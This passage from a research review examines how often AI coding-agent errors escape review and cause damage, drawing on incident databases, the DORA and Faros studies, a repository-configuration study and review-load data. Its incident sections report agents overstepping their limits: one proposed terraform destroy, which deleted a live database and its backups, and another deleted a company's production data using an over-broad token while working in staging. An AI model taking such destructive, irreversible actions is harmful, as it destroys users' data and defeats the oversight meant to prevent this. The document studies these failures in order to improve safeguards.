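After seeing their results from the first round, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second, up from 28%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but the checks they ran were better targeted. The improvement may reflect practice as well as feedback.

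A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs replication. If the result holds, reviewers would catch a smaller share of a more capable model's errors, because such a model makes fewer visible mistakes to keep them alert.

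### What incident records can show

If governance mostly changes the damage, the same kinds of failure should appear under tight and loose supervision, but with different consequences. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 695 incidents from two public databases, though many involved chatbots rather than coding agents. The user took part in every step in 453 incidents, and the AI system acted on its own for longer stretches in the other 242. All 12 failure modes they identified, such as going beyond the request or leaving an error undetected, occurred at both levels of autonomy.

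Errors at low and high autonomy differed in how far they spread and how easily they could be reversed. At low autonomy, one error put invented references in a consultancy's report, and they went undetected until an outside academic spotted them after publication. At high autonomy, the coding agent of Lovable, an app-building service, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. The flaw affected more than 170 apps, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy.

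Wang and colleagues built their categories mostly from low-autonomy incidents, so they were less likely to find a failure mode unique to high autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents were also mostly more recent, so they involved different systems. The finding concerns kinds of failure, not their frequency, so an agent with more freedom could still make more errors of every kind.

Incident collections can't show whether automatic approval raises the risk of an incident, because they rarely include runs in which nothing went wrong. If there were 30 incidents in a million runs with automatic approval and 10 in 100,000 runs without it, the rates would be 30 and 100 per million runs. Automatic approval would look safer despite having three times as many incidents. Of the 290 file-damage reports, 80 (28%) involved automatic approval, but we can't tell whether that is disproportionate without knowing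 what share of all sessions use it.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals for their agents. Two of the agents deleted tables in live databases. The company recorded no security incident because the tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, but the same permissions would have let the agents delete important tables.

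Reports are also a poor guide to which failures are most common. Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 72 caused harm in real use, while 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) therefore separates the two in its 487 records. Mittal and colleagues found that neither the number of Reddit posts about a failure nor users' unprompted memories matched how many users had experienced it. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it before being prompted.

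Even the cause of a known incident can be disputed. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate an environment, which interrupted a customer service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said that AI was not the cause. The accounts are compatible if the agent made a bad decision that tighter permissions would have kept it from carrying out. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, public databases usually lack sensitive evidence such as an agent's recorded reasoning.

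### Two deleted databases

In February 2026 the developer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, and described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the username alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a state file listing the ones it manages. Claude had advised against putting both sites in one set-up, but Grigorev did so to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

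The state file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old state file across. The agent then replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run. The command deleted the platform, its database and the automatic backups.

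| What went wrong | Factor | What might have happened otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state file was missing | Context | Terraform would not have created duplicates |
| Two sites shared one set-up | Governance | A clean-up of the new site would probably have spared the old one |
| The agent swapped the state file and chose a command that deletes everything listed in it | Capability | A more careful agent might have seen that the list included the platform |
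| Nobody checked what the command would delete | Verification | A list of the affected systems would have shown the live database |
| The database had no deletion protection, and the same command could delete its backups | Governance | The data would have survived, or Grigorev could have restored it |

Like the request to send a file to the auditor, the command looked harmless because the danger came from an earlier step that was not visible in the command itself. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

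Grigorev's later changes affect different terms of the formula. Agents no longer run Terraform commands, and Grigorev reviews every plan, which lowers the chance of escape. Separate backups, with a daily restore test, reduce the loss. Keeping the state file in shared storage makes the original error less likely, because Terraform will have the right information whichever computer it runs on.

The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent had been working on a task in staging, a test environment. Wang and colleagues put the deletion time at roughly nine seconds, too short for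 anyone to step in.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the hosting company Railway's side of the incident. The agent had used an access token stored on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious. The agent sent its request through Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel it.

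So the loss from one wrong decision depended on which route the agent took. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Another agent could still make the same mistake, but its user would have two days to notice and undo it.

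## Do well-organised teams have fewer failures from agent-written code?

Separate backups, narrow access tokens and reading a plan before running it are ordinary good practice, and some teams did all this long before they used agents. Two large studies of working software teams disagree on whether such teams have less trouble with agent-written code. DORA, the research programme on software delivery, concludes that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses a team already has. The software-analytics company Faros, however, reports that quality fell in well-run organisations just as it did in others.

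A well-organised team may have fewer failures after adopting AI simply because it had fewer before. Testing whether good organisation also limits the *increase* in failures, which would be an interaction effect, requires comparing how much failures change after adoption in well-organised and less organised teams.

### DORA's survey

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on more than 100 hours of qualitative research and a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted in June and July 2025. It combines the answers to two survey questions into a measure of failure called instability. The first question is what percentage of changes to a live system degrade the service and need fixing, and 38% of respondents put this above 16%. The second is what percentage of recent deployments were unplanned and made to fix a bug that users could see.

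All these figures are respondents' own estimates. The same people also described their AI use and working conditions, so someone unhappy at work may report both poor practices and frequent failures, even if neither causes the other.

DORA found that, among people with the same traits, environment and processes, greater AI use was associated with more reported instability (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). This is an average effect, so it doesn't show whether AI does more damage in a bad environment than in a good one. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the effects are in standard deviations, so they can't be read as a number of extra failures.

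The amplifier claim is that AI's effect depends on the organisation using it. DORA lists seven practices that it says strengthen AI's benefits, including a clear AI policy, a healthy data ecosystem and a good internal platform. But in the report's summary, the benefit they strengthen is organisational performance. For failures, the summary gives only AI's average effect. A practice could help a company perform better with AI without making its software fail less often.

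DORA also sorts teams into seven profiles, from "harmonious high-achievers" to teams held back by old systems. Comparing failure rates across these profiles would be circular, because instability is one of the eight factors DORA used to define them.

As a more concrete example of amplification, the report's foreword describes a trial at Adidas in which teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems gained 20–30% in productivity, while teams tied to a slow central system gained little or nothing. CircleCI (2026), which sells software for automated building and testing, found a similar spread in 28 million runs of its customers' workflows. The busiest 5% of teams nearly doubled their daily runs in a year, while the median team's rose by 4%. Both results concern output, and a team that ships twice as much may also have more failures.

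The survey is also weak evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode. A newer edition might have included more agent users, but Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reports that DORA has cancelled the 2026 survey and annual report in favour of observational research. DORA's 2026 publication on AI, which DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) dates to May, is a guide to calculating the return on AI spending.

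### Faros's telemetry

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from about 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher, monthly incidents 57.9% higher, bugs per developer 54% higher and bugs per pull request 28.7% higher.

Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. AI use generally grew over the two years, so the high-use quarters are mostly the later ones, and the figures include the effects of anything else that changed in that time. Faros also reported only metrics with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which tends to exaggerate the reported effects.

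The incident figures are hard to reconcile. Pull requests merged per developer rose by 16.2%, so if monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, unless the number of developers changed a lot. The bug figures roughly fit together, since 54% more bugs per developer implies about 33% more per pull request.

One possible explanation is that Faros averages each team's percentage change, so a few teams with very low starting figures could dominate the result. For example, if three teams see no change and a fourth goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 11, the average rise is 250%. The metrics may also come from different sets of teams.

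Faros says that organisations with strong engineering performance before AI, established practices and high DORA scores suffered the same decline as the rest. But its text gives no cut-off for this group, no separate figures for the two groups, and no estimate or test of the difference between them. Even if a test found no significant difference, that would show the groups were alike only if the confidence interval was narrow.

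Under 1% of the pull requests came from agents that no person had started. However, Faros attributes much of the recent growth in accepted AI code to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code editing files directly, so its data are more relevant to coding agents than DORA's.

Faros' later update, *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), covers the most recent 12 months. Monthly incidents rose by 125.4% and bugs per pull request by 43.9%, while incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%. Faros takes the 14.5% figure as a sign that individual changes have become safer than they were during the initial move to AI. But if this rise came on top of the earlier one, incidents per pull request would now be nearly four times their original level.

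Pull requests also grew in size by 71.8% in the update, so incidents per changed line would have fallen by about a third and bugs per changed line by about a sixth. These figures are rough because dividing one average change by another doesn't give the change for a typical team. The same year of data could support the conclusion that AI-assisted code got worse per pull request or better per line. The update does not compare mature organisations with others.

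Data on what happens to code after it merges is also hard to interpret. In the earlier data, the number of lines deleted for each line added rose to 9.6 times its previous level. At that rate, a team that used to delete 20 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 192, and its codebase would be shrinking. That is very unlikely to be typical, so a few teams have probably pulled this average up too.

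Faros offers three explanations for the deletions. Developers may be replacing poor AI code, removing old systems that were once too expensive to tackle, or improving code sooner than they otherwise would have. The first explanation would count against AI and the other two in its favour. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know the age of the deleted lines and choose a cut-off. A one-month cut-off would miss faults that take longer to appear, while a one-year cut-off would include code that had served its purpose.

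Faros has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It sells a system for monitoring and controlling AI-assisted engineering, and recommends richer context and guardrails for agents. Well-run companies would have less reason to buy that system if their existing practices already protected them. DORA also has an interest, since it belongs to Google Cloud, which sells AI tools.

### How both claims could be true

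Scale may partly explain the disagreement. Suppose a well-run organisation has 1 incident per 100 pull requests before AI and a badly run one has 5, and both have the average increase that Faros first reported.

| | Incidents per 100 pull requests, before | After | Increase | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-run organisation | 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Badly run organisation | 5 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 3.4 |

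Good organisation gave no protection in percentage terms, as Faros says, but AI widened the gap between the two organisations from 4 incidents to almost 14, as DORA's word "amplifier" suggests. The product model fits this example without an interaction term, while the additive model needs a large one. Incident rates for both kinds of organisation, before and after AI adoption, would show whether real companies follow this pattern.

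A simple comparison of failures could also hide a benefit of good organisation, because well-organised companies use more AI. In a survey of 820 professionals by Perforce (2026), another software vendor, 72% of organisations with mature practices had AI embedded across their software work, compared with 18% of those with immature practices. A mature organisation might therefore have fewer failures per AI-written change but more in total.

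### Measuring organisation from the files teams commit

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, estimate separate effects for two groups of projects. They measure one narrow aspect of organisation, the files that a team commits to its repository to configure AI tools. Their scale, the Repository AI Maturity Profile (RAMP), has four levels:

- Level 1: no AI configuration;
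- Level 2: rules, settings or coding standards for AI tools;
- Level 3: reusable capabilities, such as named agents and packaged commands;
- Level 4: workflows that coordinate several agents.

A repository's level is the highest one for which it has at least one file. The researchers built an automatic classifier using 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Two thirds of these repositories were at Level 1. When people labelled files from 35 other repositories, their labels matched the classifier's level for 34 of them. But the scale counts only whether a file exists, so a placeholder scores the same as carefully maintained rules. It also misses guidance kept in a wiki or enforced by reviewers.

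The study then applied the scale to 509 open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents. Of these, 236 had no AI configuration and 273 had some. Earlier work had estimated the average effect of adoption. As Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recount, Hao He and colleagues found that projects adopting Cursor sped up only temporarily, while static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed higher. Agarwal and colleagues studied more autonomous agents and found average rises of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity. The new study reuses Agarwal and colleagues' data to test whether those averages combine two groups with different results.

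All three studies use difference-in-differences or a closely related method, which compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change in similar projects that did not. Suppose an adopter's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,650 while the scores of comparable projects grow by 10%. Without the agent, the adopter's score would probably have reached 1,100, so the estimated effect is a 50% increase over that level.

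Projects adopted agents in different months, so the RAMP analysis predicts how each adopter would have developed without an agent, using data from its own earlier months and from projects that had not yet adopted one. It then measures how far the actual results differ from the prediction. This removes lasting differences between projects, such as one team always having written simpler code. It assumes that, without agents, adopters would have followed the same trend as the comparison projects.

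The main comparison covers 396 "agent-first" repositories, where an agent was the first AI coding tool used. Of these, 214 had no configuration and 182 had some. The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The last column shows the growth without configuration divided by the growth with it, with an interval calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Rise without configuration | Rise with configuration | Ratio of growth (95% interval) |
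| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive complexity | 52.7% | 26.7% | 1.21 (0.91 to 1.59) |
| Static-analysis warnings | 24.1% | 14.0% | 1.09 (0.89 to 1.33) |
| Duplicated code | 15.4% | 14.2% | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.20) |
| Monthly commits | 37.6% | 27.5% | 1.08 (0.89 to 1.31) |
| Lines added | 48.1% | 68.7% | 0.88 (0.56 to 1.39) |

Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose 53% in repositories without configuration and 27% in those with it. Two projects that started with the same score would therefore end about 20% apart. Configured projects added more lines, so they don't seem to have kept complexity down by writing less code.

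These outcomes are evidence about how hard the code may be to maintain, but only indirect evidence about how often it fails, because none of them is a count of errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also note that agents' style of writing may by itself raise the complexity score.

### Is the gap statistically secure?

Complexity rose significantly in each group, but that doesn't establish that it rose more in one than in the other. The study estimates effects as changes in logarithms, 0.423 without configuration and 0.236 with it, so the gap is 0.187. Treating the groups as independent, its standard error is

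√(0.118² + 0.077²) = 0.141

The gap is 1.33 times its standard error (p-value about 0.18). For warnings, the gap is 0.085 with a standard error of 0.101 (p-value about 0.40). Every interval in the table includes 1, so the data are compatible with configuration making no difference. For complexity, they are also compatible with a much larger benefit than measured.

The two estimates are not fully independent, because the study compares both groups with the same projects that did not adopt agents. If those projects grew unusually slowly, both estimates would be too high, and subtracting one from the other would cancel part of the error. The true standard error of the gap is therefore probably smaller than 0.141.

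The complexity gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of at least about 0.6. A rough calculation, based on the 606 shared comparison projects and around 200 adopters in each group, puts the correlation at about 0.25, which would give a p-value of about 0.13. The gap in warnings would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.8.

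A study would need roughly 1,800 agent-first adopters, four to five times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a real complexity gap of the measured size. The paper's claim that maturity "strongly moderates" the effect on quality is stronger than these numbers support, although the paper also describes its findings as hypothesis-generating.

Across all 509 adopters, complexity rose by 54.4% at Level 1 and 39.8% at Level 2, with no clear change at Levels 3 and 4. But the top two levels contain only 63 repositories, and 36 of those had used AI tools in a code editor before adopting agents, compared with 22 of 236 at Level 1. Some of the apparent benefit of advanced configuration may come from this earlier experience, or from AI having already made the code more complex before the agent arrived.

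Combining all adopters also nearly removes the difference in warnings, which rose by 23% without configuration and 20% with it. Configuration makes almost no difference to duplicated code in the main group, but across all adopters duplication rose by 16.0% without configuration and by a non-significant 5.9% with it. At Level 4, duplication rose by 31.4%, perhaps because those teams use agents most heavily.

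### What else could explain it

Even if the gap were well established, configuration files might not be its cause, because teams that write rules for their agents may also test and review more carefully. The configured repositories were more established projects, with a median of 174 stars (a GitHub measure of popularity) against 55, and 389 pull requests against 87. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of discipline that has always kept a project's code simple, but not of discipline that matters only once an agent starts producing code, such as careful reviewers sending back its most tangled changes.

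Agents may also have written a larger share of the code in the unconfigured repositories. Based on the study's averages, agents opened about 17% of all pull requests there, compared with 9% in the configured ones. If every agent-written change adds the same amount of complexity, complexity would rise by a larger percentage in the unconfigured repositories even if the files had no effect.

The size of the codebase could have a similar effect. Adding 500 points of complexity is a 50% rise for a project that has 1,000, but only a 25% rise for one that has 2,000. The study compares the groups' age, popularity and pull requests, but not the size of their code. The configured projects had many more pull requests, so they may well have been larger.

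Teams with configured repositories may also have used stronger models, because a team that takes trouble over its agent's instructions may also pay for the best model. Of the possible alternative explanations, this one makes it hardest to separate the effect of context from that of capability. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out, because they have no record of which models the teams used.

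Another problem is that the researchers classified every repository by its state in November 2025, so they counted many as configured for months when they may have had no configuration file. In the main comparison, only 3.8% of the configured repositories, or about seven of 182, had committed a configuration file before the month in which they adopted an agent. The rest added one in that month or later.

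Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this probably makes the benefit look too small, because some teams will have written rules in response to problems the agent had already caused. The bias could also run the other way. Teams that get good results may keep using the agent and write instructions for it, while others give up before writing any. The files would then appear to help even if they had no effect.

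Some of the imperfections would hide a real benefit. For example, a company that keeps its AI rules in internal software counts as unconfigured, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The gap in complexity also widened in the months after adoption, as one would expect if the files helped, but better review, stronger models or a smaller share of agent-written code could also explain this. The comparison of warnings is weaker still, because the unconfigured projects already looked worse before adoption.

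### Why files might improve code without raising success rates

In controlled experiments, general context files had no clear effect on how often agents completed tasks. The association in the RAMP data could still be causal, because the studies measure different things. A rule against unexplained numbers in code, or an instruction to run a style checker before finishing, can reduce warnings without helping the agent pass more tests. Agents usually follow their instruction files, so such rules plausibly change the code.

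Real repositories also differ from single-task benchmarks in time scale. In a real repository, the agent may copy habits from its own earlier untidy code. A small improvement in each change could add up over six months, even if it would be too small to notice in a single task.

Both results are too imprecise to contradict each other, though. The experiments couldn't rule out a useful gain in success, and the RAMP interval for complexity runs from a modest harm to a large benefit. The files could help a little with both success and complexity, or with neither.

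An experiment could separate the effect of rules files from the effect of the teams that write them. Researchers would recruit projects about to adopt the same agent and model, give a rules file to a randomly chosen half beforehand, and then track both errors and complexity. With enough projects, random assignment would rule out discipline, model choice and the order of events as explanations for any difference.

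Such an experiment would also have to run for a long time, because a rule that helps in the first six months can go out of date as the code changes, and agents tend to follow outdated rules too. In the companies' repositories, teams never modified 74% of their AI configuration files after first committing them. The outcome data cover only the first six months after adoption.

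## What happens when agents produce code faster than people can review it?

A rules file may improve an agent's code, but it doesn't add reviewers. One developer can run several agents at once, and someone still has to read their code. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). If more capable agents produce more changes and leave reviewers less time for each one, the share of errors that reviewers miss depends partly on capability. A forecast that treats that share as fixed will then misjudge the effect of a better agent.

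### Fewer errors per change, more errors in total

In the earlier example, an agent submits 10,000 changes a year, with 20 escaped errors. The team then switches to an agent that makes half as many errors per change, and developers submit twice as many changes with it.

| | Changes | Error rate | Share of errors that escape | Escaped errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 20 |
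| New agent, if review stays as good | 20,000 | 1% | 10% | 20 |
| New agent, with hurried review | 20,000 | 1% | 20% | 40 |

The number of escaped errors doubles from 20 to 40, but it would have stayed at 20 if review had remained as good. To keep it at 20 with the weaker review, the new agent would have to cut the error rate to 0.5%. The increase is easy to overlook because 0.2% of changes contain an escaped error both before and after the switch.

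How many errors get through depends on which changes the team reviews. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the new agent's changes as carefully as before and merge the other half unread. If they choose at random, 110 errors escape, 100 of them in code nobody read. If they can pick out the riskier half, and it contains 90% of the errors, 38 escape.

Fixing past errors can also take time that people would otherwise spend on review. Xia and Miller found that in projects where the agent-written share of the code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds of a human commit being corrective were about 9% higher the next month.

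### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The company set no limit on spending for the tools. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

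The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are in the size of the effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

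Review changed even more.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Of every 100 pull requests before this growth, 11 had no human review and 39 had written comments. For each of those 100 there were 310 afterward, of which about 99 had no human review and about 65 had written comments.

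Commented reviews grew by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This is consistent with a limit on how much code each person can read carefully. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

Pull requests began to queue for careful review. Among those that received comments, the slowest tenth at first took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The delay across all pull requests fell sooner because more of them bypassed the queue. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the loss of human review was partly a management decision.

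### What a steady revert rate can show

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and pull requests per developer 1.8-fold. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reverted more changes if the new review process had let through many that visibly broke the product.

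It is much weaker evidence that the share of escaped errors stayed the same. Leaving aside reverts of sound changes,

revert rate = share of merged changes that are faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that the team undoes

Suppose 2% of merged changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they revert 40% of those. The revert rate is then 0.4%. If the faulty share doubles to 4%, but people notice only 40% of the faults and revert only 25% of those, the revert rate is still 0.4%.

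The change in the review process could explain both declines. People who haven't read the code may be slower to notice its faults, and an agent can make fixing a fault as quick as undoing the change. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other type. He et al. can't tell whether the extra fixes corrected old defects or new ones.

They tested whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem mainly to have been busier. The test doesn't show whether the fix touched the same code, and it doesn't count repairs by colleagues. The revert figures are similarly limited because they count pull requests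 that undo earlier changes without identifying whose code was undone.

Some faulty changes can stay in the code indefinitely because they give nobody a reason to revert them, such as an optimization that merely fails to speed up a program. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 of 30 merged agent changes meant to make software faster brought no significant gain or made it slower.

### Review rates in 224 organisations

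*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured human review in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. It identified AI-written pull requests by traces such as an agent's signature. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests had such traces, but the true share is higher because many tools leave none.

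People reviewed roughly 80% of pull requests without traces of AI throughout. The rate for AI-written ones was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests. In June 2026, weighting by pull requests gave review rates of 78.8% for those without AI traces and 71.2% for AI-written ones, while weighting by contributors gave 78.2% and 78.1%. The gap seems to come from projects that merge many AI-written changes for the size of their team, where reviewers are most likely to be overloaded.

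People were least likely to review pull requests from 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June 2026 rate was 44%, which means much of the decline came from projects that entered the data later. Without the fleet accounts, the overall review rate was about 77% in both early 2024 and June 2026.

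Human review comments became sparser on pull requests both with and without AI traces. Reviewed pull requests had 3.96 human comments per 1,000 changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026, those without AI traces had 1.82 and those with them had 1.44.

Most of that decline reflects longer pull requests. Going by the study's totals, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to about 600 for those without AI traces and 770 for those with them. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by roughly a quarter for both kinds, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline in comments per line as a sign that reviewers paid less attention. But AI reviewers may already have raised some of the minor points, and the line counts include files such as automatically generated code that no person would read.

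Other data suggest that agents' work is often not reviewed independently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Among those with a recorded review, agents were the only reviewers for 58% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the same account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of human ones.

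Such records understate human oversight, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. They may also leave out the projects under the most pressure. Some have stopped accepting pull requests, and *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that these projects do not appear in any new sample. The paper also cites a 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges in the Faros data.

### Does less review lead to more defects?

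*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on software in general, in which projects with more participation in review had fewer defects after release. Evidence about agent-written code is scarcer and harder to interpret.

Xia and Miller compared the rates at which later commits changed or deleted agent-written and human-written lines in 177 projects. The rate for agents' lines relative to people's was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's pull requests that merged without review. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 12%, and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

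The outcome is also a poor measure of defects, because it counts any later change, including an improvement. Xia and Miller found no clear difference overall in how often later commits changed agents' and people's lines, but corrective commits changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. An analysis of corrective changes alone could therefore give a different answer about review. They also estimated a higher burden from agents' code in projects that changed test files more often, although testing might be expected to reduce it. This result was not statistically significant.

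*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked individual merged agent changes and found that a later pull request fixed 4.5% of them within 30 days. Across all projects, the changes that needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within the same project, however, a change with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

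More review is unlikely to have caused the faults. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also contain more errors, so comparing changes within a project can make review look harmful. Comparing across projects can make review look more helpful than it is, because projects that review more may also write better requests and tests.

### Can automated review make up the difference?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that teams should stop requiring human review for routine changes. Its reasoning is that people with too much plausible code to review approve it without real scrutiny, so the requirement causes delay and gives false assurance. The paper proposes that an independent agent review the code, and that people step in only when the agent's confidence is low or the change is risky. It presents no new experiment, but the rise in silent approvals at the company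 is consistent with its claim about how people review.

We can use the company's figures to estimate roughly how good the AI reviewer would have to be. We assume that a human review with comments stops half of the errors in a change, that a silent approval stops none, that errors are spread evenly across changes, and that human and AI reviewers miss errors independently. The table compares the old mix of reviews with the new one, and its last column allows for the 3.1-fold growth in volume.

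| Share of errors an AI review stops | Errors that escape, old mix | Errors that escape, new mix | Total escaped errors, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 78% | 78% | 3.1 times |
| 70% | 70% | 37% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 67% | 22% | about the same |

An AI reviewer that stopped only 15% of errors would make up for the lost human review on each change, so Monperrus could easily be right that a typical change is no less safe. But unless the coding agents make fewer errors, the AI reviewer would have to stop about 90% of errors to keep the total number that get through from rising.

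The middle row roughly matches the best AI reviewer's results on open-source code in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. That reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found later. With it, the total would stay level if the agents also made about 40% fewer errors per change. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Monperrus concedes this and proposes using several different reviewers.

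Automated review can also increase the volume of work it is meant to handle. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's, while submissions from bots kept rising. Most of those bots follow fixed rules, so the result may not apply to coding agents. Maintainers may also have adopted the tool because they were getting busier.

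Settling the question would require a trial that randomly assigns changes to AI review alone or to AI review plus human review. The researchers would have to look for faults the same way in both groups, for example by tracing every incident to the change that caused it and having experts examine a random sample of merged code. Escaped errors are rare, so distinguishing a rate of 0.2% from 0.4% would take about 12,000 changes in each group. A trial with planted defects could be smaller, since about 350 defects per group would be enough to distinguish a review process that misses 30% from one that misses 40%, but planted defects may not resemble the ones agents make.

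The trial would also have to give reviewers a realistic workload. If half of the changes skip human review, reviewers have twice as long for each remaining change, and human review will look better than it would if the same people had to read everything.

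## How can a study tell the models apart?

None of the experiments described so far varied capability, context, verification and governance together. Most changed one factor and held the others fixed, so they can't show how any two factors combine.

### Crossing all four factors

The smallest suitable experiment has two levels of each factor, and so 16 set-ups. For example:

| Factor | Low level | High level |
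| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A weaker model | A stronger model |
| Context | The repository alone | The repository plus short, accurate notes |
| Verification | The project's own tests | The same tests plus an independent reviewer that can block a change |
| Governance | The agent may run any command | Deletions and releases need a person's approval |

The researchers run every set-up on every task more than once, in random order, with the same harness and time limit. They also need a simulated live system that the agent can damage, and a thorough set of final tests that neither the agent nor the reviewer sees.

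Studies should record errors at submission, escaped errors and damage separately. They should count escaped errors per task attempted. The share of errors that escape is harder to compare between models, because a strong model's errors come from a different and probably harder set of tasks than a weaker model's.

Running only eight of the 16 set-ups would halve the number of runs. But in the standard half-size design, the interaction between capability and context cannot be separated from the one between verification and governance, even if each set-up is run many more times. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) similarly tested four features of Claude Code's context files in 24 conditions instead of the 120 needed to cover every combination of their levels. This was enough to estimate all four main effects but only three of the six two-way interactions.

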